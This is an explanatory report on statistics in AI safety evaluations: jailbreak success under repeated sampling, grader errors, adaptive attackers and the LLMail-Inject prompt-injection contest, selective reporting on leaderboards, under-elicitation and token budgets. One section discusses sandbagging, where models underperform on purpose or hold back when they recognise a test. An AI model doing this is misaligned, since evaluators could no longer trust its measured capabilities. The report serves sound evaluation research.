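Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model, which refused them all when asked once. The researchers then sent each request 100 times with the same wording. A crude grader, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 100%. A language model with detailed scoring instructions gave 50%, and an informal check by hand gave about 42%. Repetition seems to have produced harmful answers to many of the requests, but the crude grader doubled the number, partly by counting gibberish.

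*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) casts doubt on the better graders too. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful. Four other graders did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison of attacks, repeated sampling had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after a correction for false alarms.

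*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated sampling is often less affected by false alarms than sampling a single answer. Two people checked 400 flagged answers for the study. Most of the repeated runs contained several harmful answers, so one mistake by the grader rarely changed the result.

The two findings are compatible, because one flagged answer in 10,000 is much weaker evidence than 20 in 100 that the model gave a harmful answer for a goal. If half of all flagged answers are false alarms, a single flagged answer has a 50% chance of being real, but five have a 97% chance of including at least one real one, provided the errors are independent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects the success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. This is about right when each goal has one flagged answer, but it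 lowers the rate too much when each has several.

Testers should therefore continue after the first apparent success, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends. Stopping there, as He and colleagues do, saves money but leaves only one flagged answer per goal. Even several flagged answers may not be enough, since graders can make the same mistake each time. On some goals in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the graders nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong. A person should check at least the goals whose result depends on one or two answers.

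False alarms make a model look more dangerous than it is, and they can also hide real differences between safeguards. If the grader marks most goals as achieved by the hundredth attempt regardless of what the model does, a much better safeguard will barely change the score.

### Attackers who learn and accounts that get banned

SABER treats attempts as independent, but a person who reads a refusal and tries something else changes the odds of success. Before the repeated attacks described above, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute had developed new attacks specifically for the model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They developed the attacks on one set of tasks and measured success on another. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated environments, so an attacker can use what they learn from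 one target against others.

CAISI does not count the attempts its team spent developing the attack, so the 81% rate applies to someone who gets the finished attack from a website. Someone who has to invent the attack would need many more attempts.

When each attempt builds on the last, the order of attempts matters as well as the number. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that repeatedly rewrites its prompt. On one small model, it achieved 64% of its goals with five separate searches of up to five rounds each, and 16% with a single search of up to five rounds. A rival attack achieved 32% with one answer and 66% with five. The ranking therefore reversed when they limited the first attack to one search and allowed the rival five answers. They changed both the number of attempts and the number of fresh starts, so the result can't show which mattered more.

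In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a contest to hijack a model with hidden instructions, teams could adapt their attacks as they went. Against three defences, successful teams averaged 89, 159 and 506 submissions before their first success. Measuring only whether teams eventually succeeded could make these defences look equally weak, although one took nearly six times as many submissions to beat as another. These averages are only a rough guide because they leave out teams that never succeeded, and the spread between teams was larger than the averages.

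Real attackers may not get 506 attempts. Companies limit the rate of queries, look for abuse and suspend accounts, as He and colleagues note. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because researchers who submitted harmful queries often had their accounts suspended.

Suppose an attack has a 1% chance of success per attempt and each failure has a 5% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker has about a 17% chance of succeeding before being banned, whereas success would be almost certain with unlimited attempts. Opening ten accounts raises the chance to 84%, so the number of accounts may matter more than the number of queries. Bans offer no protection for a model whose weights anyone can download.

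### Choosing N before the test

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend starting with a threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, resources and constraints, and using it to define exactly what to estimate. Setting N, the number of attempts, requires asking how much money and time the attacker has, what each attempt costs, and how soon the company would notice. The tightest of these limits determines N. For example, if an attacker can afford 2,000 conversations but has only ten accounts, each banned after about 20 conversations, N is about 200. If the model's weights are public, the company can't ban the attacker, and N is 2,000.

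These estimates are rough, and the evaluator's guess about bans or budgets could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so evaluators have good reason to publish a curve showing ASR@N for every N up to the largest number tested. He et al. and Nguyen et al. both recommend this, and OpenAI's card reports its worst-case defender rate as a function of the attacker's budget. Readers who expect a more persistent attacker can then look further along the curve. The curve also shows whether the rate has levelled off or is still climbing, and whether the ranking of two attacks or models changes as N grows.

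Plotting the curve requires no extra attempts, because a log of 200 attempts per goal already contains the results for every smaller N. Evaluators can also use the curve to estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires. From 200 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that three attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to achieve 95% of their goals. The attacks actually needed 484, 320 and 223. Such estimates are useful for setting a budget, but they apply only to attackers who keep repeating the same attack.

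An evaluator who reports a curve must still choose N if a decision depends on the result. A developer whose limit is 50% could pass at ten attempts and fail at 100. The evaluator should write down in advance which point on the curve the decision will use, what counts as an attempt, and how people will check the grader, then publish the whole curve alongside that point.

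## Picking the best or worst result after the fact

A developer who completes several runs and then decides which to publish is choosing partly by luck. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high and the lowest is usually too low, an error known as the *winner's curse*.

### Twenty runs of one test

Suppose a model takes a 200-item test and has a 50% chance of solving each item. The standard error of one run is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Scores from many such runs roughly follow a bell curve around 50%. The highest of 20 independent draws from a bell curve averages 1.87 standard errors above the middle, so the best of 20 runs comes out about 6.6 points too high and the worst about 6.6 points too low. The same happens if the tester tries 20 equally good prompts once each. The highest-scoring prompt will seem several points better than the rest purely by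 chance.

| Independent runs | Highest score, on average | Lowest score, on average | Chance that at least one run reaches 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 48.0% | 17% |
| 5 | 54.1% | 45.9% | 37% |
| 10 | 55.4% | 44.6% | 61% |
| 20 | 56.6% | 43.4% | 85% |
| 50 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 99% |

If a policy requires extra safeguards at a score of 55%, this model will probably trigger them by chance within ten runs. A more dangerous model can also avoid them by chance. If the threshold is 50% and a model's true score is 55%, it has about a 7% chance of scoring below the threshold in a single run and a 75% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs.

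A team can pick the most reassuring result without planning to. After an alarming score, it may look for a fault, find something plausible and run the test again. If the alarm threshold is 55%, a model whose true score is exactly 55% reaches it in about 53% of runs, but in four runs in a row only about 8% of the time. A team that allows itself three reruns and stops at the first score below the threshold will therefore get a reassuring result about 92% of the time.

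These figures assume independent runs, but runs that share the same items aren't fully independent. An unusually easy set of items raises all 20 scores together, so it doesn't help any run beat the others, though it still inflates whichever score is chosen. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the selection error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 6.6 points to 4.7. If the ten runs with the expert prompt in the earlier cyber example had been independent, the best would have scored about 12 points above the average. But the result could change from run to run on only 20 of the 40 tasks, which reduces the expected gap to about 7 points, close to the 8 in the example.

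### Better prompts and lucky runs

When testers try 20 different prompts, the one that scores highest may really be better. A good prompt reveals an ability that a poor one left hidden, and it will do so again when the test is repeated, whereas a lucky run reveals nothing about the model. The highest score usually reflects both a better prompt and some luck.

Suppose the prompts' true scores have a typical spread of 3.5 points, equal to the noise in one run. The best of 20 prompts will score about 9 points above the average prompt, but only half of that lead will be real, so it should fall to about 4.7 points if the testers run that prompt again. Reporting only the result of this second run is the simplest way to separate ability from luck.

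Choosing by one noisy score can also discard the best candidate. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports its author's results in a contest on Kaggle, a data-science site that shows entrants a public score but ranks them on a private one. The author's entry with the highest public score, 0.856, had one of the worst private scores, while the entry with the best private score, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844.

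### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A well-documented dispute about choosing among results involves the product leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores similar to chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that a few companies tested many unreleased variants on the site under code names and could then publish only the best.

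For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers sampled about 5,900 of the site's contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had made it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, plus 16 on the leaderboard for image understanding. Google had ten. The counts are approximate because some models gave no clear answer. According to the paper's conference abstract, the company with 27 variants then published one model, which ranked second. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

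Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice under different names to see how much scores could differ by chance. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Arena, which operates the site, replied publicly that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company free to choose between the two scores would publish the 1069.

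The two sides disagreed most about how much a company can gain. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raises the expected top score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten variants, which conflicts with the paper's appendix. Arena put the gain at about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena explains that Singh and colleagues' simulation mixes real differences between variants with sampling noise, while Arena's simulation used identical variants.

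Once luck is separated from real differences between variants, the estimates of its effect are fairly close. For 50 identical variants, Singh and colleagues calculate that picking the best adds 17.7 points, but their approximation runs high, and the exact expected maximum is about 14. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) projects 10 points for 27 variants with 3,464 votes each. Luck therefore seems to add 10 to 15 points, and the rest of the gain comes from variants that really do get more votes. In one worked example from Singh and colleagues, the variants' true scores have a typical spread of 20 points and the noise is about 6, so around nine-tenths of the winner's lead would remain in a retest.

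Arena sees no harm in that part, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This argument is mostly right for someone choosing a chatbot, provided the company releases the winning variant, but it is less convincing as a defence of the ranking. A company that enters 27 variants will tend to rank above an equally good company that enters one, and Singh and colleagues show in a simulation that a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one this way.

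The gain may also be specific to Arena's users. Singh and colleagues trained otherwise identical models with and without data from the site. With 70% Arena data, the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while the score on a general knowledge test fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human votes.

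Arena's best argument is that people keep voting after a model's release. Luck in the first 3,000 votes doesn't carry over to the next 3,000, so the excess in the score fades. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough fresh votes come in. This covers more models than the operators' original proposal, which applied only when a company had tested more than ten at once. However, the current rule requires only "enough" fresh votes, while the proposal specified 2,000.

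Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score and capping private variants, perhaps at three at a time. Arena's policy in force in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating stabilises. Companies that want a score listed before the public release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested. Fresh votes correct for a lucky score, but readers still can't tell whether a model was a company's only candidate or the best of 27.

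The number of variants a company tried matters most when the margin between models is small. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) examined 394 claims that one model outranks the next and found that most margins were too small to support the claim, even assuming no hidden testing. On another leaderboard, one contested claim would hold if the company had tried five variants but not if it had tried 20.

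Most safety tests also have no equivalent of continued voting, since they use a fixed set of items and often an AI grader. The projected 10 points for human voting rises to 41 when one AI judge with one prompt replaces the voters, because the judge's quirks don't average out as votes accumulate. A tester who picks the best of many settings may be picking it partly because it suits the grader.

### The highest score in a danger test

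A developer might reasonably report the highest score it ever saw on a test for dangerous capabilities, because overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it. Attackers will also look for the best prompt. And if any run over the threshold triggers safeguards, the developer can't explain away an inconvenient run.

This is a good argument for reporting the best setting, but a weaker one for reporting the best run. An attacker can reuse a better prompt but can't reproduce a run that happened to go well across 200 unrelated items. The attacker doesn't need to, because retrying one target until something works is enough, and pass@k measures that directly. In the cyber example, the best run's 62.5% overstates the success rate of someone who tries once and greatly understates that of someone who keeps trying.

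The maximum also rises with the number of runs, so using it penalises careful testing and gives developers who want to avoid safeguards a reason to test less. If any run at 55% or above triggers safeguards, the model in the table has a 9% chance of a false alarm with one run and a 99% chance with 50.

Cautious testers can instead use the upper end of a confidence interval. For a single run that scores 50%, the 95% interval reaches about 57%, slightly above the expected best of 20 runs. Unlike the maximum, this limit moves towards the true score as testers add items, so a developer with a safe model has a reason to test more.

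Reporting the maximum is most misleading when readers compare models. Suppose an old model with a true score of 50% had 20 runs, and a new model with a true score of 53% had two. On average, the old model's best run will score 56.6% and the new model's 55%. Both scores are too high, but the comparison makes the new model look less capable than the old one. The developer could then argue that the new model is no more capable than the one already on sale and needs no extra safeguards.

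Giving each model the same number of settings and attempts largely solves this. If the effort was unequal, testers can adjust for it afterwards. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, mention a method by Dodge and colleagues for estimating the best score to expect from a search of a given size. With 20 scores for the old model, a tester can repeatedly draw two at random, keep the higher one and average the scores kept. In the example this gives about 52%, which can be fairly compared with the new model's 55%. Both figures are still too high, but by about the same amount.

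Bell and Kampman also recommend reporting the results for every reasonable setting, which psychologists call a *multiverse analysis*. They say that trying many ideas on a benchmark and publishing only the most promising is a form of "hypothesizing after results are known", a practice that contributed to psychology's failed replications. The maximum score is useful if a developer publishes all its other scores too, but readers can't tell how much of it is luck unless they know how many runs were done.

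### Separate items for tuning and scoring

Testers can avoid the winner's curse by using some items to choose a setting and others to score it. A July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap. Testers use an *exploratory set* of two to five items to try things by hand and read the model's answers. They compare prompts and other choices on a *tuning set*, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the *final test set*, which they don't look at while tuning and use only for the reported score. The guide calls failure to separate the data "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work.

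With 200 items, a tester might use four for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. If 20 prompts are all equally good, with a true score of 50%, and the runs are independent, the highest-scoring prompt will average about 57.7% on the tuning set and 50% on the final set. The final score is noisier, with a standard error of 7.1 points on 50 items, twice that of the full test. Accepting this noise to avoid the inflated score is usually worthwhile, because readers can judge the noise from a published margin of error but can't tell from a selected score that it was the best of 20.

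The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and considers the absolute number of items more important, so a very large benchmark doesn't need 70% for tuning. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, keeps 500 of its 1,670 items for its leaderboard and never publishes them. Its developers also compare each model's score on these 500 items with its score on a separate validation set. A much higher validation score suggests that the model has trained on the validation items.

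A final test set is valid for only one use. If testers see a disappointing final score, change the prompt and try again, they have started tuning on the final items. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect of reusing items by having models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, keeping each change that scored better on a fixed set. In a preregistered study, the last score on a 16-item set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on separate items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

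### When there are only 20 tasks

Long agent tasks are expensive to write and run, so an evaluation may have only 20 of them. The Network's guide excludes agent evaluations from its scope but says many of its practices apply to them. The three-way split might assign two of the 20 tasks to exploration, 14 to tuning and four to the final score.

Four tasks are too few to measure a success rate precisely. The final pass can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and for a model that can solve half of all such tasks, the standard error is 25 points. That model has a 31% chance of solving at most one of the four. Running more attempts on the same four tasks wouldn't remove the luck in which tasks were chosen. The tuning set isn't much better, because with 14 tasks the best-scoring of 20 equally good settings could look about 25 points better than it is.

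The best alternative is to tune on different tasks. Testers can develop the prompt and tools on similar public tasks, freeze them, and then use all 20 test tasks for the final score. The standard error falls to about 11 points, and selection adds no bias. A setting developed on other tasks may suit the test tasks poorly and make the model look less capable than it is, so the practice tasks need to be close to them in length and type.

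If no similar tasks exist, testers can choose the setting on all 20 tasks, discard those results and make fresh attempts at the same tasks. Like Arena's fresh votes, this removes the advantage the chosen setting gained from lucky attempts, but the setting may still suit these particular tasks unusually well. For example, a prompt that tells the model to check the backup folder may have scored best only because two of the tasks hide a password there. Reviewers can check the prompt for such hints. On a danger test, any remaining error makes the score too high, which is easier to accept than the uncertainty of a final score based on only four tasks. It still distorts comparisons with a model that had no such tuning.

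*Cross-validation* uses every task both to choose a setting and to score one, but never at the same time. Testers divide the 20 tasks into five groups of four. For each group, they choose the setting that did best on the other 16 tasks and record its score on the four left out, then average the five scores. This needs no further attempts if they wrote all the candidate settings in advance and ran each one on every task. Different groups may have different winners, so the average describes the method of choosing a setting rather than any single setting. Cross-validation doesn't work if someone writes new prompts after reading transcripts from all 20 tasks, because the tasks left out may have influenced those prompts.

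Testers can also keep the result they selected and correct its score statistically. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) does this for leaderboards by resampling the results, which reduces the inflation but leaves nearly tied models hard to rank. A correction needs a record of every candidate, including those the testers dropped early.

For a score of 50% on 20 tasks, even the best of these methods gives a 95% interval that extends more than 20 percentage points in each direction. If a model scores near a threshold, the developer needs more tasks or other evidence before treating it as safe.

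## When an evaluation fails to draw out what the model can do

Using separate test items reduces the effect of luck on a score, but it can't correct a test setup that holds the model back. If a hacking task calls for a debugger and the testers didn't supply one, the model may fail in all 20 runs, and the consistent results will look reassuring.

*Elicitation* is the work testers do after training to make a model show what it can do, for example by writing better prompts, adding tools or fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples). The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ability a test drew out and the ability a particular user or attacker could draw out. *Under-elicitation* is testing that leaves this gap.

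### Whose gap it is

How much a test understates what a model can do depends on who would be using the model. A test with a plain prompt and no tools may show everything a curious teenager would get from a free account, but much less than three professional hackers could get with $50,000 and two months. Testers therefore need to specify the attacker's skill, money and time before they can say whether they tried hard enough.

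The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) July 2025 guidance, *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, distinguishes attackers by their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and their computing resources. The protocol is a checklist for AISI's researchers, with steps for setting a baseline, running a pilot, fixing obvious failures, working through the known prompting techniques and sharing negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

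Attackers can partly make up for a lack of skill by spending more on tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a 2026 AISI study, reports that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million produced gains of up to 59% and required no technical sophistication from the operator. A test with a small token budget is therefore a poor guide to what an unskilled attacker with more money could do.

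The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science defines elicitation as reaching the level relevant to what the test is meant to measure, so testers don't always need the highest score they can get.

### Why a capable model scores badly

Refusals are the easiest cause to understand, and developers test helpful-only versions of the model to avoid them. Some refusals, such as a vague answer that leaves out the important step, are hard to spot, so testers have to read the transcripts of failed attempts.

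A prompt that works well for one model may confuse another, so giving every model the same prompt may favour the one it was written for. The Network recommends using the same scoring rules for every model but allowing different prompts when the aim is to find each model's best performance.

Missing tools can hide an ability almost completely. In *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark on judging scientific work, accuracy on one family of questions rose from near zero to about two-thirds when models could use tools. The documents available to the models predated the answers, so the models couldn't look the answers up.

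A poor scaffold can waste a large token budget. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long task it eventually loses track of its earlier work. *Compaction* deals with this by replacing older material with a summary that the model writes. Without compaction or something similar, a model with a budget of 50 million tokens may be unable to use most of them.

The company or tester running the model can also accidentally make it perform worse, for example by compressing it to save memory or formatting its input incorrectly. The Network suggests checking a few items against published scores before starting the full test.

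Many testers never try fine-tuning, although an attacker can do it with any model whose weights are public. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service. In 2024, AISI listed the launch of such a service among the changes that should prompt new tests of a model already on the market.

Small losses from these causes compound. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, calculate that if nine aspects of a setting each preserve 90% of a model's performance, 39% remains. They also sketch how nine such downgrades could reduce a score of 80.8% on a software benchmark to 9.9%. This is only an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates and the three measured ones also involve a change of model.

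### Underperforming on purpose

A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models followed instructions to underperform on selected subjects, and other work in which some models underperformed strategically without being told to. A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. Testers can search its written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like an evaluation", but it may recognise a test without writing that down.

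Psychologists can catch people who fake memory loss by giving them a test with two options per question. Someone who knows nothing gets about half right, so a score of 10% suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested this method on small language models. When told to underperform, the models tended to favour particular answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option B will score at about chance, so the check will miss it.

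Detectors that read a model's internal activity have problems too. According to the research summary in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), their results vary from model to model, and they generalise poorly across types of deception.

Testers may have more success restoring a model's hidden ability than proving that the model hid it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team built models that underperformed and another team tried to identify them. Some models were *password-locked*, meaning their makers had trained them to do badly unless the prompt contained a particular phrase. Training on the same kind of tasks as the test restored the ability of every underperforming model. Training on other tasks was less reliable, because a model could keep hiding selected skills.

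Training can also fix both accidental and deliberate failures, so testers who only need to know what a model can do don't have to determine whether it failed on purpose. But they need good examples to train on, which may not exist for the most dangerous tasks, and they may teach the model something it didn't already know.

### Raising the token budget

The best recent evidence of under-elicitation comes from tests with different token budgets. In March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular reported tests of models released by the end of November 2025 on their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens.

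AISI's runs at this limit cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, which an attacker could easily afford. AISI's suite in later work had 71 tasks, so five attempts at each would cost an evaluator roughly $3,500 per model at the average price. On a suite of that size, 8% is only about six tasks, and AISI warns that its samples were too small for precise success rates.

AISI researchers then extended the work to other subjects in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. The model learned whether each answer it submitted was right in one condition, and only that its answer had been saved in the other. It could keep submitting answers in both, and the scaffold used compaction on long attempts. The table gives the average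 gain over the usual published budget, with both conditions combined.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Raised to | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
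| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those two benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, by contrast, all six models stopped improving within its usual small budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program.

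McFadyen and colleagues also included existing results from ten models on AISI's 71 cyber tasks. All ten were still improving at 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on what the same setup could achieve with more tokens.

As with pass@k, some of these gains overstate what an attacker who can't check answers could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any submission was right, even if the model couldn't identify which one. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't.

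How testers divide a token budget can matter as much as its size. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt solved 41.7% of questions, while splitting the same number of tokens among ten shorter attempts solved 60.6% at least once. On FrontierMath, three of the six models did worse with the split budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but that continuing a long attempt eventually helped less than starting independent ones.

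*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance plateaued, rather than rising steadily, as attempts got longer. Its tests left out compaction (compressing earlier text), which AISI relied on, and this may explain some of the difference between their results. A plateau shows only that more tokens don't help in that setting, and a better scaffold might still improve performance.

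### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

An agent uses tokens each time it reads a file, runs a command or corrects a mistake, so a task with more steps tends to need more tokens, even if no single step is difficult.

AISI compared the time skilled people need for a task with the fewest tokens any tested agent used to solve it, across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks. Token use rose roughly in proportion to human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI's fitted trend implies that a week-long task would take billions. A fixed token cap that is enough for the short tasks therefore stops agents partway through the long ones.

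The clearest case is "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours, up from an earlier estimate of 14. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, which is about 1.5 million tokens per expert hour using the 20-hour estimate. If every task used tokens at that rate, a cap of 2.5 million would stop a model before it finished any task that takes an expert more than an hour and 40 minutes, however capable the model.

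In practice, the rate varies a lot. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's main cyber suite on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens each. AISI estimates that these tasks take experts at least eight hours. Newer models may waste fewer tokens. AISI warns that the relationship could change, so testers can't safely calculate a token budget from task length alone.

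### When a low cap is justified

AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for one purpose, tracking the *80% time horizon* in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). This horizon is the length of task, measured in expert time, that a model completes with 80% probability. AISI estimated in February that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

AISI admits that the cap understates what models can do. But if it had given the 2024 models 2.5 million tokens and the 2026 models 50 million, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the models. The cap also keeps the test difficult enough to be useful, because without it the newest models solve so many of the tasks that AISI could not calculate a time horizon for them.

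This is a good reason to use a low token budget, provided that readers use the result only to compare models under that budget. The measured speed of progress also depends on the budget. AISI later found that, for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time were five months at the lower budget, it would be about three months at the higher one.

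The estimated horizon of the best models also rose from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours as of May, so the 14-hour figure appears to be an extrapolation. It is still a much better warning than the two-hour figure for someone deciding whether to release a model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing old and new models at matched budgets over a wide range, which keeps the comparison fair and still shows how the models perform at the largest budgets.

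### What no success in n attempts proves

Suppose a tester makes n independent attempts at a task and all of them fail. If the chance of success per attempt is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation, which statisticians call the *rule of three*, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) gives the example of 520 attempts without a harmful answer, for which the upper bound is 0.57%, or about one in 174. With only ten attempts, the exact bound is 26%.

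An attacker whose chance of success per attempt equals the 0.57% bound would have a 99.7% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

The attempts must also be independent, but many sets of harmful prompts contain several versions of the same request. Kaur calculates that with ten versions of each request and a modest correlation of 0.1 among them, the effective number of prompts falls by a factor of 1.9. The 520 prompts then count as about 274, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.1%.

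A red team's whole campaign also counts as one attempt here. If the team sends 100 messages and fails, the formula gives a bound of about 3% with n = 100, but the correct n is 1, which gives a bound of 95%.

The bound also applies only to the setting tested. Suppose a task needs 30 million tokens and the testers allow two million. A million failed attempts would give an upper bound of 0.0003% on the success rate, but the model might still succeed on its first attempt with 30 million.

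### Trying the test on a capable model

A failed search is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the search would probably have found the ability in a model that had it. Testers can check this with a *positive control*, a case known to have the property they are looking for. (Clinical researchers call a trial's power to detect a real effect its assay sensitivity.) If the testers' method also fails on the positive control, its failure on the new model is very weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

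Kaur puts this into a formula. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure succeeds on a dangerous model, and q₀ the chance that it reports success on an acceptable one. For a capability test, q₀ might be above zero because the grader makes mistakes or the task has a shortcut. Each independent failure multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model can break into a certain type of network. The team's procedure succeeds on 90% of capable models and wrongly reports success on 10% of the others. If the procedure fails on the new model, the odds that the model is capable fall from 1 to 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, so the probability falls from 50% to 10%. The table compares this procedure with two worse ones.

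| Success on capable models (q₁) | False success on other models (q₀) | Probability of danger after one failure | After three independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 5% | 46% | 37% |
| 90% | 85% | 40% | 23% |

With the procedure in the middle row, a reader who began undecided should still be nearly undecided after a failed test. In the bottom row, a red team could advertise a 90% success rate and still provide weak evidence, because its method reports success on almost everything. Kaur therefore argues that an attack success rate alone can't establish how much a failed attack means.

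A good procedure can replace many prompts. Kaur calculates that one failed campaign of the kind in the top row provides as much evidence as about 4,400 harmless answers to a fixed list of prompts, for deciding whether a model gives harmful answers once in 1,000 times or once in 2,000.

The estimate of q₁ also needs a margin of error. If a team's procedure succeeds in nine of ten tries on positive controls, the true success rate could be as low as 61% (a one-sided 95% bound). At that rate, one failure on the new model would reduce the probability of danger only to about 30%. Kaur notes that laboratories often build suitable reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

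Password-locked models can serve as positive controls, because their makers know which ability is hidden. Using an older model that has already done the task under another setup takes less work. If no model has yet shown the ability, a human expert can at least attempt the task through the same interface, to check that it is possible with the tools provided. None of these is a perfect stand-in for the new model. If the new model recognises tests and holds back while the control model doesn't, the procedure will look more sensitive than it is.

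### Weak settings in academic research

People often turn to academic papers to learn what AI can't do, and Gringras and Salahshoor found that many of these papers test old models and leave out important settings. They identified 18,574 papers, many of them in medicine, that evaluated language models and were published between January 2022 and April 2026. They compared models using an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks.

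In the median paper, the best model tested was 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap between tested and available models grew by about four points a year.

Most papers don't give a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Under other assumptions, the median gap ranged from 3.8 to 14.8 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.52 points. The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size, although researchers who disclose their test dates may also be more careful in other ways.

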